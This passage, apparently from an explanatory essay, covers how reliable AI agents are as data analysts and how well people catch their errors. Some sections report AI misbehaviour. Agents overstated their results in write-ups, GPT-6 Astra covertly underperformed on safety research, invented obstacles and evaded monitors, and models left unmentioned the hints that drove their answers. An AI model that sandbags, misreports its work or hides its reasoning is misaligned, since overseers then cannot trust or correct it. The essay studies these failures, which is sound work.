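Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to show how unusual a reported result is. It measures how often other acceptable analyses of the same data would give a result this extreme. A p-value instead keeps the analysis fixed and considers new samples of data.

Suppose a researcher reports a strong positive effect, and 6 of 200 sampled analyses give an effect at least as large. The one-sided m-value is 6/200 = 0.03. Miao and colleagues normally use a two-sided version, which doubles the smaller tail:

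m = 2 × min(share of analyses with results ≤ *t*, share with results ≥ *t*)

Here *t* is the reported result, and the two-sided m-value is 0.06. A researcher should decide which version to use before she sees the result, because the choice can move the m-value across a threshold such as 0.05.

Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method called the Agentic Bootstrap, which resamples analyses rather than data, as an ordinary bootstrap does to measure uncertainty. A language model first writes descriptions of several researchers, some with opposed beliefs and one with no stated belief. Several agents then work from each description and record every analysis they try, including those they would normally discard. Other agents repair errors in the analyses and remove any that still have major flaws. The program compares the reported result with the results of the remaining analyses.

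For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the review. The whole exercise cost about $100. About 71 percent of the estimates were negative. Miao and colleagues compared the analyses by their z-statistics, which are the estimates divided by their standard errors. A z-statistic below −1.96 or above 1.96 is significant by the usual standard. The middle 95 percent of the z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a highly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

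They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these had been random draws from the same collection as the agents' analyses, about 5 percent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. One anti-immigration analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, which corresponds to an extremely small p-value. But its m-value was 0.03, meaning that about 1.5 percent of the agents' analyses were at least as negative.

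Miao and colleagues regard this excess of extreme results as consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams, but it could have other causes. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. The agents' analyses, unlike the human ones, had also gone through a review that corrected their standard errors. If a team underestimated its standard error, its z-statistic would be too large and its m-value too small, even if the team had reported everything it did.

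A small m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong. Suppose that in the hospital's study of phone calls, 194 of 200 analyses treat code 1 as an answered call, while the other 6 follow the codebook and use code 2. The six correct analyses could have a one-sided m-value of 0.03 because all the others made the same mistake. An unusual result is a reason to ask the researcher why she chose her method.

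The m-value is also only an estimate. If it is based on 6 of 200 independent analyses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. But the 200 analyses might come from only two runs, and analyses within a run tend to resemble one another, so Miao and colleagues resample whole runs when they calculate the uncertainty. The m-value also depends on the model and prompts, though when the team rebuilt the collection with Codex, 93 percent of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

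### Shuffled and altered data

A researcher can also check whether an agent would report the same effect in data that contain none. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) does this by shuffling each column of a dataset separately. The hospital's file would still contain every patient's age, treatment and outcome, but in different rows, so any relationship between them would disappear.

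The agent answers a yes-or-no question about the real data and the shuffled data on a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 100 (a firm yes). Rewolinski and colleagues also make five kinds of changes that should not affect the answer. They add irrelevant columns, replace the column names, shuffle the column names, begin the prompt by stating a strong belief that the answer is yes, or begin it by stating a strong belief that the answer is no. In their main experiment, they use each change 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, which gives 100 answers for each.

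They then apply two checks. The *Yes check* tests whether the average answer for the real data is reliably above 50. The *Overlap check* tests whether those answers differ enough from the answers for the shuffled data. If *f* and *g* are smoothed curves showing how often each answer occurs in the two sets, the overlap is the area under both curves:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues required an overlap below 0.2, though users can choose another threshold.

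They tried the checks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets. Five datasets passed both checks. One, about schools, passed only the Yes check. The agent's average answer there was 55.8, but the overlap of 0.28 was too high to rule out that it was responding to noise. The other five failed both. A positive conclusion was therefore poorly supported in six of the 11 cases. The agent's average answer was no in five of those six, so this does not mean it was usually wrong, but a researcher who runs it only once may happen to get a yes. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its answers were.

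A researcher can also easily test whether her wording steers the results. Allen and Peterson recommend asking for the same analysis in neutral, confirming and disconfirming terms. If the estimates differ, she knows that the wording has influenced them, even if she can't tell which estimate is best.

Shuffling cannot detect a misleading relationship that exists in the data. Suppose the hospital's nurses mostly phoned patients who were already recovering well. Those patients would return to hospital less often even if the calls did nothing. The agent would find this pattern in every run on the real data and in none on the shuffled data, so the claim that calls prevent readmissions would pass both checks.

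### When agents agree and are wrong

Runs of the same model are not independent. If 20 runs all misread the hospital's codes, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single run. If each run instead had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Using models from different companies helps, but Bertran and colleagues warn that these models may share blind spots from their training data.

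Gao and Xiao showed how agents can come to agree without becoming more accurate. The agents first revised their reports after other agents reviewed them. Many changed their methods, but the spread of estimates stayed about the same. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, four of which measured the price impact of trading in the same way. 99 percent of the agents ended up using that measure, and the range covered by the middle half of their estimates shrank by 80 percent.

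The five reports disagreed about how to measure trading volume. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The agents that switched seem to have copied an example without considering which measure suited the question. Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were no more correct than the first ones. Because agents may copy what they read, a laboratory that wants independent analyses should keep its agents from reading one another's work.

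### Worse than people, or only cheaper to steer?

The evidence does not show that agents are less consistent than people when nobody pushes them toward an answer. In the immigration study, the agents reached similar verdicts to the human teams and, for most outcomes, similar estimates. People's beliefs may influence their results too, though researchers disagree about how much. The original studies of immigration and red cards found no strong association between teams' beliefs and their results, but Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis of the immigration data found a clear one.

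Agents are cheaper to steer than people. A run of 100 analyses by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and a user can change an agent's beliefs by editing a paragraph. The gap between the two sides' estimates was smaller among the agents than among the human teams, but the gap between their z-statistics was about nine times as large. An agent that can choose among 100 analyses may be better at finding a result that looks conclusive. But the human teams worked under different conditions, so the larger gap may reflect the number of analyses the agents had to run as much as the models themselves.

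Laboratories that use the same model may also make the same errors. If 50 laboratories use it, one odd choice may appear in all their papers, and other researchers may mistake the agreement for confirmation. Errors might partly cancel out if 50 human teams each made their own odd choice.

Nobody has yet given people and agents the same instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues note that nobody asked the human teams to select supporting results, so there is no human figure to compare with Claude Code's 18 of 20. Allen and Peterson propose parallel experiments with human analysts and with people who use language models. The experimenters could simulate data with a known answer and randomly assign human analysts, agents, and people working with agents to a neutral request, a stated belief, or a request for a particular result. Each participant would have the same limit on the number of analyses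 and report one estimate and one verdict.

If people and agents moved equally far from the truth under the same limit, the main difference between them would be cost. If agents moved further, they would be cheaper but worse analysts under pressure. The experimenters should then lift the limit, because a real user can keep asking. The group of people working with agents would be the most informative, because scientists who use these tools already have their own hypotheses and decide which of the agent's results to publish.

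## Can anyone catch the errors?

Scientists who publish an agent's results also have to catch its mistakes. Every position except refusing to use these models depends on their being able to do so. Publishing the code guards against errors only if a reader finds them, and a model's good record is weak evidence if its testers missed some of its failures. A scientist can check the work herself, have another model check it, or rely on the model's own account of what it did.

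### Teams with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code or data, and propose two further tests of the findings. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

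| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could affect the claim under test, such as a mistake in how the code defines the outcome.

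The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024, so its result for the AI-led teams is out of date. Claude Code has since completed most of the similar tasks in Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark.

The gap between the first two groups may have lasted longer because everyone in both could read everything. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. The difference is only just significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049), but clearer after adjusting for the event, the software and the team's experience (p = 0.006). Some researchers may have left part of the search to ChatGPT. Skilled coders without it may also have tried harder because they knew they were competing with a machine. A stronger model would find more errors itself, but people would also have more reason to stop looking for them.

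None of the groups did well. The average team missed about 85 percent of the errors that the organisers already knew of in some of the papers. The regression results imply that even human-only teams missed nearly 80 percent. Participants had one day and no reward for finding errors, so a motivated reviewer with more time might do better.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes 77 people who worked with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible false information. Those who accepted little of it tended to read the task closely at the start and work more independently after checking the chatbot's answer. Those who accepted more kept returning to the chatbot's text. The study did not assign people to these habits, so careful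 people may be more likely both to work this way and to accept less false information.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people review data analysis. They gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language descriptions of eight sales data analyses by a Llama model. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. The reviewers still found no flaw consistently, and each missed some serious ones. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten reviewers noticed.

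When Virk and Liu divided the explanation of that task into clear steps, eight of nine new participants noticed. When they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra text distracted them. People most often overlooked things the analysis had left out, such as the effect of holidays on sales.

These reviewers had no professional experience in data science, and scientists would probably do better on their own data. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of overreliance in nine studies and no such evidence in four others. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the other studies used paid online participants, who had little reason to be careful.

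But expertise helps only if something prompts the expert to use it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts who checked AI-written analyses. They first looked at what the AI had done, and when something looked wrong, they checked whether the results made sense. A silent error doesn't prompt that second check. People also give more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it agrees with their own mistake, according to research cited in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026). A hospital researcher who believes that code 1 means an answered call will be reassured when the agent's script assumes the same.

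One remedy is to make people work on the problem before they see the AI's answer. This has reduced overreliance in experiments, though it takes more effort and people tend to dislike the most effective versions. The hospital researcher could look up the codes and write down which patients belong in the study before she opens the script.

### What a reviewer gets to see

Reviewers also need access to the right material. In the study by Miao and colleagues, reviewers passed most of the analyses by agents with opposed beliefs, but they could not object to the 99 analyses they never saw.

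*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests how much a fuller record helps reviewers find errors. It describes a research agent that saves its work at regular checkpoints. The agent's developers planted errors in a paper about one of its projects and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and the code found one planted error in total. The other four also had an auditing agent that could search the project's records, and they found an average of 3.5 each. The difference is large, but the groups were very small.

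The developers also let auditing agents work alone. They took 50 claims from a research report and altered 25 to make the results look better. They scored the audits with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if an auditor finds most of the false claims and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 when it had the system's records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

The same model did worse with records from Kosmos and a simpler coding agent. One Kosmos report gave 58.7 percent instead of the correct 44.3 percent, and three of six auditors missed the error because the summary they consulted only pointed to the file with the correct value. The developers were testing their own system against competitors, so an outside test would be more convincing.

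In these tests, the false claims contradicted the records. If an agent had misread the hospital's codes from the start, its records would contain the same misreading as its report, so an auditor comparing the two would find no contradiction.

### When a second model repeats the analysis

Another kind of check has a second model redo the work. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 1,032 tasks with five models as analysts. The analyst wrote out its steps in words, followed by code and a conclusion. The inspector, GPT-4o, received the written steps but not the code, and wrote its own code from them. The analysis counted as reproducible if both programs gave the same result.

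Reproducible answers were right significantly more often than irreproducible ones. When the analyst revised its irreproducible answers after feedback from the inspector, accuracy on those tasks rose by about four percentage points. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider reproducibility a good sign of quality.

Reproducibility is a much weaker sign of correctness on difficult tasks. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, the inspector could reproduce 71.6 percent of the answers from OpenAI's o3-mini in its best setup, but no model in any setup got more than 35.6 percent right. So at least half of o3-mini's reproducible answers were wrong by the benchmark's standard. Two human analysts got 66.5 percent right after about 240 hours of work.

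The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but the limitation is in the method. An inspector that follows the instruction "compare patients with code 1 to everyone else" will reproduce the hospital's wrong result exactly. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that both models can make the same mistake, and they want a person to judge the written steps.

A second model is more independent if it chooses its own steps. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, data and main claim for each of 180 published studies, but not the original code. It analysed each study five times and produced a usable effect size for 169 of them. It reached the original conclusion in 80 percent of those, and its average estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the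 published one in 24 percent.

People had already reanalysed 82 of these studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 95 percent of them, and the human analysts did in 83 percent. So in at least about ten studies, the model reached the original conclusion when the human analysts did not. Its estimates also correlated much more strongly with the published ones (0.46) than with those from the human reanalyses (0.11).

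This could mean that the model relied on text it had seen, although its success rate hardly changed when Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section or supplied only the abstract, and a test for memorised results found no sign of copying. The human analysts were also free to choose quite different methods, so their disagreement doesn't show that the original studies were wrong. To find out how reliable the model's confirmations are, someone would have to give it claims known to be false and count how many it confirms.

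In nine runs, the model also reported the wrong kind of test statistic, which turned into an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. Holtdirk and colleagues caught the error because they had planned to inspect any effect above 10. A similar error that produced an effect of 0.4 would have looked normal and been harder to catch.

### Ten known problems in one paper

The economist Michael Wiebe could test chatbots on errors only he knew about. A charity had hired him to extend a 2021 paper by Enrico Moretti, which found that inventors in larger technology clusters produce more patents. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe describes ten problems in Moretti's paper. Two of them undermine its evidence that cluster size causes the extra patents. The *American Economic Review*, which published Moretti's paper, has accepted Wiebe's comment.

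For *Can AI do replications?* (2026), Wiebe gave the paper and code to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Refine, a commercial tool that reviews papers. All three found one of the two fatal problems. The code was supposed to calculate changes within each city but did not sort the data by city first, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's.

None of the tools fully recognised the other fatal problem. Moretti had studied inventors who moved between cities, but his statistical model did not use the moves to estimate the effect. They pointed out smaller mistakes in the same analysis but missed that its whole design was wrong.

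Some of the AI tools also missed errors that others caught. Zero has no logarithm, so Moretti's code added 0.00001 to the citation counts before taking logarithms. As a result, going from no citations to one counts as a change of 11.5, while going from one to two counts as 0.7. With a more common choice, the estimated effect of cluster size on citations changes from positive to negative. GPT-5.2 noticed the problem, but the newer GPT-5.4 and Refine did not. GPT-5.4 caught a different coding error, which GPT-5.2 had found in earlier attempts but missed this time.

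Wiebe, using his own rough grading, gave the two GPT models just under 6 out of 10 and gave Refine a 2.3. He made the task easier for the GPT models by asking about one result at a time and supplying the relevant code. Refine had to review the whole paper at once and is not designed to check code. Wiebe did not test how often the tools flag correct work as wrong.

Finding flaws in theoretical arguments proved harder. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes Alexis Akira Toda, who tested several models on four published theory papers, each with a known error. No model found a true error without substantial help from him. OpenAI released its large collection of mathematical results four months later, so a current model might do better.

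### Shared blind spots

If different models miss different errors, a researcher could use several. Litvak (2026) tested this in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found the most (71), and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found the fewest (30). Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but all the systems together found 93.

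Of the 100 errors, the best systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google missed 29, 40 and 58, and the two commercial tools missed 43 and 70. If their misses were independent, all five would miss only about two of the same errors (0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.02), but they all missed at least seven. Some errors are hard for every system, and adding another similar model does little to catch them.

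All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported. Virk and Liu's human reviewers also had trouble noticing what was missing, so a person and a model working together may overlook the same omission.

Models probably share some blind spots because their training texts overlap. If much public code handles missing data badly, one model may write the bad version and another may fail to flag it. Two models can also both make errors because they receive the same incomplete description of the data. A checker with different information, such as a nurse who made the calls, may be more useful than another model with a higher benchmark score.

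Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Claude Code caught 61 and 73 percent of them when it followed a structured review procedure, but only 29 and 34 percent with a free-form prompt. A laboratory that reports only that an AI checked its analysis therefore tells readers very little about how reliable the check was.

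More thorough checking also produces more comments, and someone has to decide which are right. In Litvak's experiment, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, to find about seven planted errors in each. Some of the other comments probably identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check how many. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) warns that an auditor's own mistakes can lead it to reject correct results.

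### The model's own account

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called visible reasoning or a chain of thought, before they answer. In a data analysis, these steps might include a plan, a concern about missing values and a reason for excluding some patients. They can help a reviewer a great deal. Li and Ho used them to find that agents in their biology benchmark often noticed a warning sign and then failed to act on it.

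Visible reasoning can influence the answer, because a model produces text piece by piece and each new piece depends on what came before. But the text does not record the large calculation the network performs for each piece. Training that rewards correct final answers also does little to make a model describe accurately how it reached them. Users may see only a summary of the reasoning, if the company shows it at all.

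Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are old, but the experiment is relevant to any agent that knows the expected result. A published coefficient or a researcher's favourite hypothesis could act as a hint, and the agent's reasoning might present the answer as if it came from the data alone.

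In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

An agent's final report can mislead more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a way of training language models that worked as well as a recent human invention they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars, but the agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Epoch AI could tell because it had a measured human result for comparison, which a scientist who asks an agent a new question usually lacks.

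A model can also do weaker work than it can without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10 percent when it was safety research. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

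The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. This is weak evidence that a model would do the same in a study of hospital readmissions. A research group working on a more contested subject, such as animal experiments or weapons, has more reason to check. It could give an agent the same simulated data with a neutral purpose and with the real one, then compare the results over many runs, because a single poor analysis can look identical to an honest failure.

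### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations, without relying on what the model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

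Similar methods could provide useful evidence about a single labelling decision. A researcher with an open-weight model might find internal activity that represents a speaker's party, suppress it, and see whether the label changes from hostile to friendly. If it does, party influenced that label. She can often learn something similar with less work by deleting the party's name from the speech and running the model again, although other words may still reveal the party.

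A whole analysis is much harder to explain. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those were short. An agent may produce many thousands of words and lines of code before it reports a result. No existing method can combine the calculations behind all that text and code into a reliable explanation of why the agent excluded patients who stayed more than 30 days. Even a perfect explanation would not show whether the exclusion was right, which depends on where those patients went after leaving the hospital.

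### Sixty statements without an error

If a researcher cannot check everything in an agent's long report, she can check a random sample of its statements. Suppose she checks 60 and finds no mistakes. If a share *p* of all the statements were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.049. She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of the statements are wrong. When a sample contains no mistakes, a common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the sample size. If she had found one mistake, the limit would have been about 8 percent.

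*AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports an audit in which one agent collected results from published studies and another rechecked 30 randomly chosen papers. The second agent found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. The first agent could still have made errors on up to about 10 percent of the papers, or more if both agents tended to misread the same tables.

The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error she meets. If she would recognise only some of them, the limit rises:

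| Share of errors the checker would recognise | Highest plausible error rate after 60 clean checks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% |
| 71% | 6.9% |
| 15% | 32% |

The second row uses the best system's success rate in Litvak's test, and the third uses the average team's rate in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. Checking one statement against the data is easier than finding an unknown error in a whole paper, so a careful researcher should do much better than 15 percent. She can estimate her own rate by asking a colleague to plant a few errors in the sample.

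A low error rate also doesn't show which statements are wrong. Suppose the hospital's report contains 600 statements, and the only false one is that code 1 means an answered call. The error rate is below 0.2 percent, but the conclusion about the phone calls is worthless. A random sample of 60 statements has only a 10 percent chance of including the false one. In a real example, one missing step in the code left Moretti's data unsorted and invalidated a main part of his evidence.

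The researcher can guard against this by checking everything the conclusion depends on, as well as the random sample. For the hospital, that would mean the meaning of each code, the rule for excluding patients, the regression formula and the number the software printed. She also needs to sample from the agent's log, because a random draw from the report can't include an analysis that the agent ran and left out.

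## Does science need results that someone can explain?

A result can pass every check and still leave scientists unable to say why it is true or how the model found it. In *AI's black box problem*, a July feature in *Physics World*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't, or don't, understand. People can study an answer they don't understand yet. But an answer they could never understand would be a result that no scientist can explain, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be scientific knowledge.

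### The AlphaFold trilemma

Zakharova approaches the question through AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had measured only about 170,000 by 2020, so nobody has confirmed most of the predictions by experiment. Independent contests have shown that the system is accurate in general, but scientists still don't know a general principle by which a chain of amino acids determines a protein's shape. She sets out three claims:

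- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- A prediction that no experiment has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. If AlphaFold's untested predictions are knowledge, there must be a known principle behind them. The only candidate is whatever the network has learned about folding, which is strongly opaque.

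One response is to deny that the untested predictions are knowledge. They would then be hypotheses until a laboratory measured the protein, which is how Terwilliger and colleagues recommended treating them. Zakharova objects that scientists use predicted and measured structures in the same way, and that both can be wrong, so calling the predictions "quasi-knowledge" changes nothing in practice. But this shows only that scientists rely on the predictions, which still lack the direct observation of that protein's shape that supports a measured structure.

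Another option is to drop the demand for a known principle. Zakharova argues against this with the example of a lottery. A ticket holder with a one-in-a-million chance of winning has good reason to expect to lose, but she doesn't know that she will. Similarly, someone may know that AlphaFold is usually right without knowing that it is right about a particular protein. Zakharova also imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. It would be absurd to treat the guru's next prediction as knowledge.

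A critic could weaken the demand and also count a prediction as scientific knowledge if it comes from enough data, through methods that filter out errors. AlphaFold's predictions would then count, but the guru's would not, because nobody knows the guru's methods. Zakharova replies that this standard only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable, and leaves scientific knowledge depending on a principle that isn't knowledge.

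The weaker demand still seems more reasonable, because a prediction derived from a known theory can be false. In 1846, astronomers predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and found it where they expected. One of them, Urbain Le Verrier, later used similar reasoning about Mercury's orbit to predict another planet, which does not exist.

Zakharova's own solution is to accept that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. She builds on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science as a whole can know something that no individual scientist has in mind, such as the contents of a reviewed textbook in a library. Bird sets three conditions: the knowledge must take the form of claims, science must be able to filter out false ones, and people or institutions must be able to use the results. People can open the textbook, but Zakharova argues that human access is only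 the usual way of meeting these conditions, not a condition itself.

Her argument assumes that AlphaFold contains something like a principle of protein folding. She acknowledges that it may instead have learned shortcuts that do not represent how proteins fold, and leaves that question for separate study. In addition, other scientists have tested AlphaFold's predictions but not the principle supposedly behind them, so it is doubtful that the principle itself has passed through any filter.

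For language models, the trilemma matters more for single claims than for averages. When a political scientist uses expert labels to correct an average, those labels provide the empirical confirmation, so she doesn't need a theory of how the model processes text. An AI agent's conclusion that phone calls prevent hospital readmissions has no comparable support.

### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

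The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists cannot justify belief in a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) the way they justify belief in an instrument or an expert. But he thinks they often don't need that justification, because they can use an opaque model to find a hypothesis and then justify the hypothesis by other means.

In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were related to their algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones, and its accuracy of about 78 percent suggested a real connection. The mathematicians worked out which three inputs mattered most, guessed a formula, found counterexamples, and revised it into a theorem they could prove. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network's opacity cannot weaken it.

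His other example is a neural network that predicts where aftershocks will occur. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, it ranked the two correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the best existing theory. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Scientists can judge a theory based on those quantities as they would any other, by checking whether it agrees with established physics and predicts new aftershocks.

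This is a good defence of using an agent to suggest what to study next. If Kosmos proposes a gene that may affect how cancer cells respond to radiation, a laboratory can test the gene on new cells. The defence doesn't cover labelling, because the labels are the evidence for the published claim. Nor does it cover an agent that finds a pattern in the hospital's records and reports a p-value from the same records. The mathematicians had a proof that was independent of the network, but the hospital would need data from new patients to check the pattern independently.

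### A weak link between model and world

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists learn little about a phenomenon from a model if they lack evidence connecting the two. She calls this problem *link uncertainty* and considers it a greater obstacle than the model's opacity.

Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated even though a coin can be in a local minority without moving. Someone can learn this without knowing how a programmer wrote the simulation, or whether it used a computer at all. But the model alone shows only how segregation could arise, not that real people choose their homes this way. Many years later, researchers found some limited evidence that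 they do.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. However, its developers trained it mostly on photographs of white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones.

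The second, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients, and it was more accurate than competing methods. But it predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests did not help identify who would develop it. To Sullivan, this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Scientists can learn from it which patterns to investigate, but not yet why people become ill.

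The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man in 91 percent of pairs, and a gay woman from a straight woman in 83 percent. Its developers thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, so its accuracy provided little support for the theory.

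*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) replies that Sullivan overstates how much such networks explain. A network trained on real data is already grounded in the phenomenon, unlike Schelling's checkerboard. Jensen thinks scientists mainly lack knowledge of the causes behind the patterns the network finds, which she calls "mechanism uncertainty". The melanoma network supports her distinction, since doctors can have good evidence that a certain appearance indicates cancer without knowing why cancer produces it.

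### Three things that may be missing

When people complain that nobody can explain a result, they may mean that nobody knows what causes the phenomenon, that nobody knows how the model reached its answer, or that the researchers can no longer judge the answer for themselves. Each can be true without the others.

The hospital's five-line script is easy to follow, but even if phone calls do prevent readmissions, the script cannot show whether they work by reminding patients to take their medicine or by catching complications early. A network that reads handwritten numbers is opaque, but the numbers are not a scientific mystery. And a researcher who has left all her regressions to an agent for years may miss a wrong formula, even when the script is readable and the disease is well understood.

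Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Patients too ill to walk have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Other patients go to a fixed machine. Pneumonia appears in 800 of 1,000 portable images and 100 of 1,000 fixed ones. A network that ignored the lungs and answered "pneumonia" whenever it detected the mark would correctly classify 800 of the portable images and 900 of the fixed ones, or 85 percent overall. It would do about as well on new images from the same machines.

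The hospital then replaces the fixed machine with one that prints the same mark. The network now classifies every patient as having pneumonia. If the patients have not changed, its accuracy falls to 45 percent.

Here, an explanation of the network would have made it safer to use. Software that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the result could have marked the corner, and staff could have confirmed the problem by covering the mark there. Sullivan describes a real network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a problem that developers can discover in this way. An explanation of how pneumonia damages the lungs would not have exposed the fault by itself, but someone still needed to recognise that a mark in the corner is not a symptom.

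Now suppose the network relies on shadows in the lungs, and the hospital tests it on several hundred images from every new machine before using it on patients. A detailed explanation of how the network combines edges into shadows might interest a radiologist or suggest new research, but it would not change the error rate. The hospital already tests for the change that could have made the first network fail.

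An explanation makes a result more reliable when it shows, where tests have not, that the model relies on a pattern that could stop holding. For example, if a model recognises hostile speeches partly by the speaker's party, its labels may become less accurate when the party changes its position on immigration, even if they agreed well with expert labels the year before. Explanations are most valuable when people cannot foresee which conditions will change. When they can, testing the model under the new conditions may be easier and more certain, especially since explanations of neural networks can themselves be wrong.

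### Illusions of understanding

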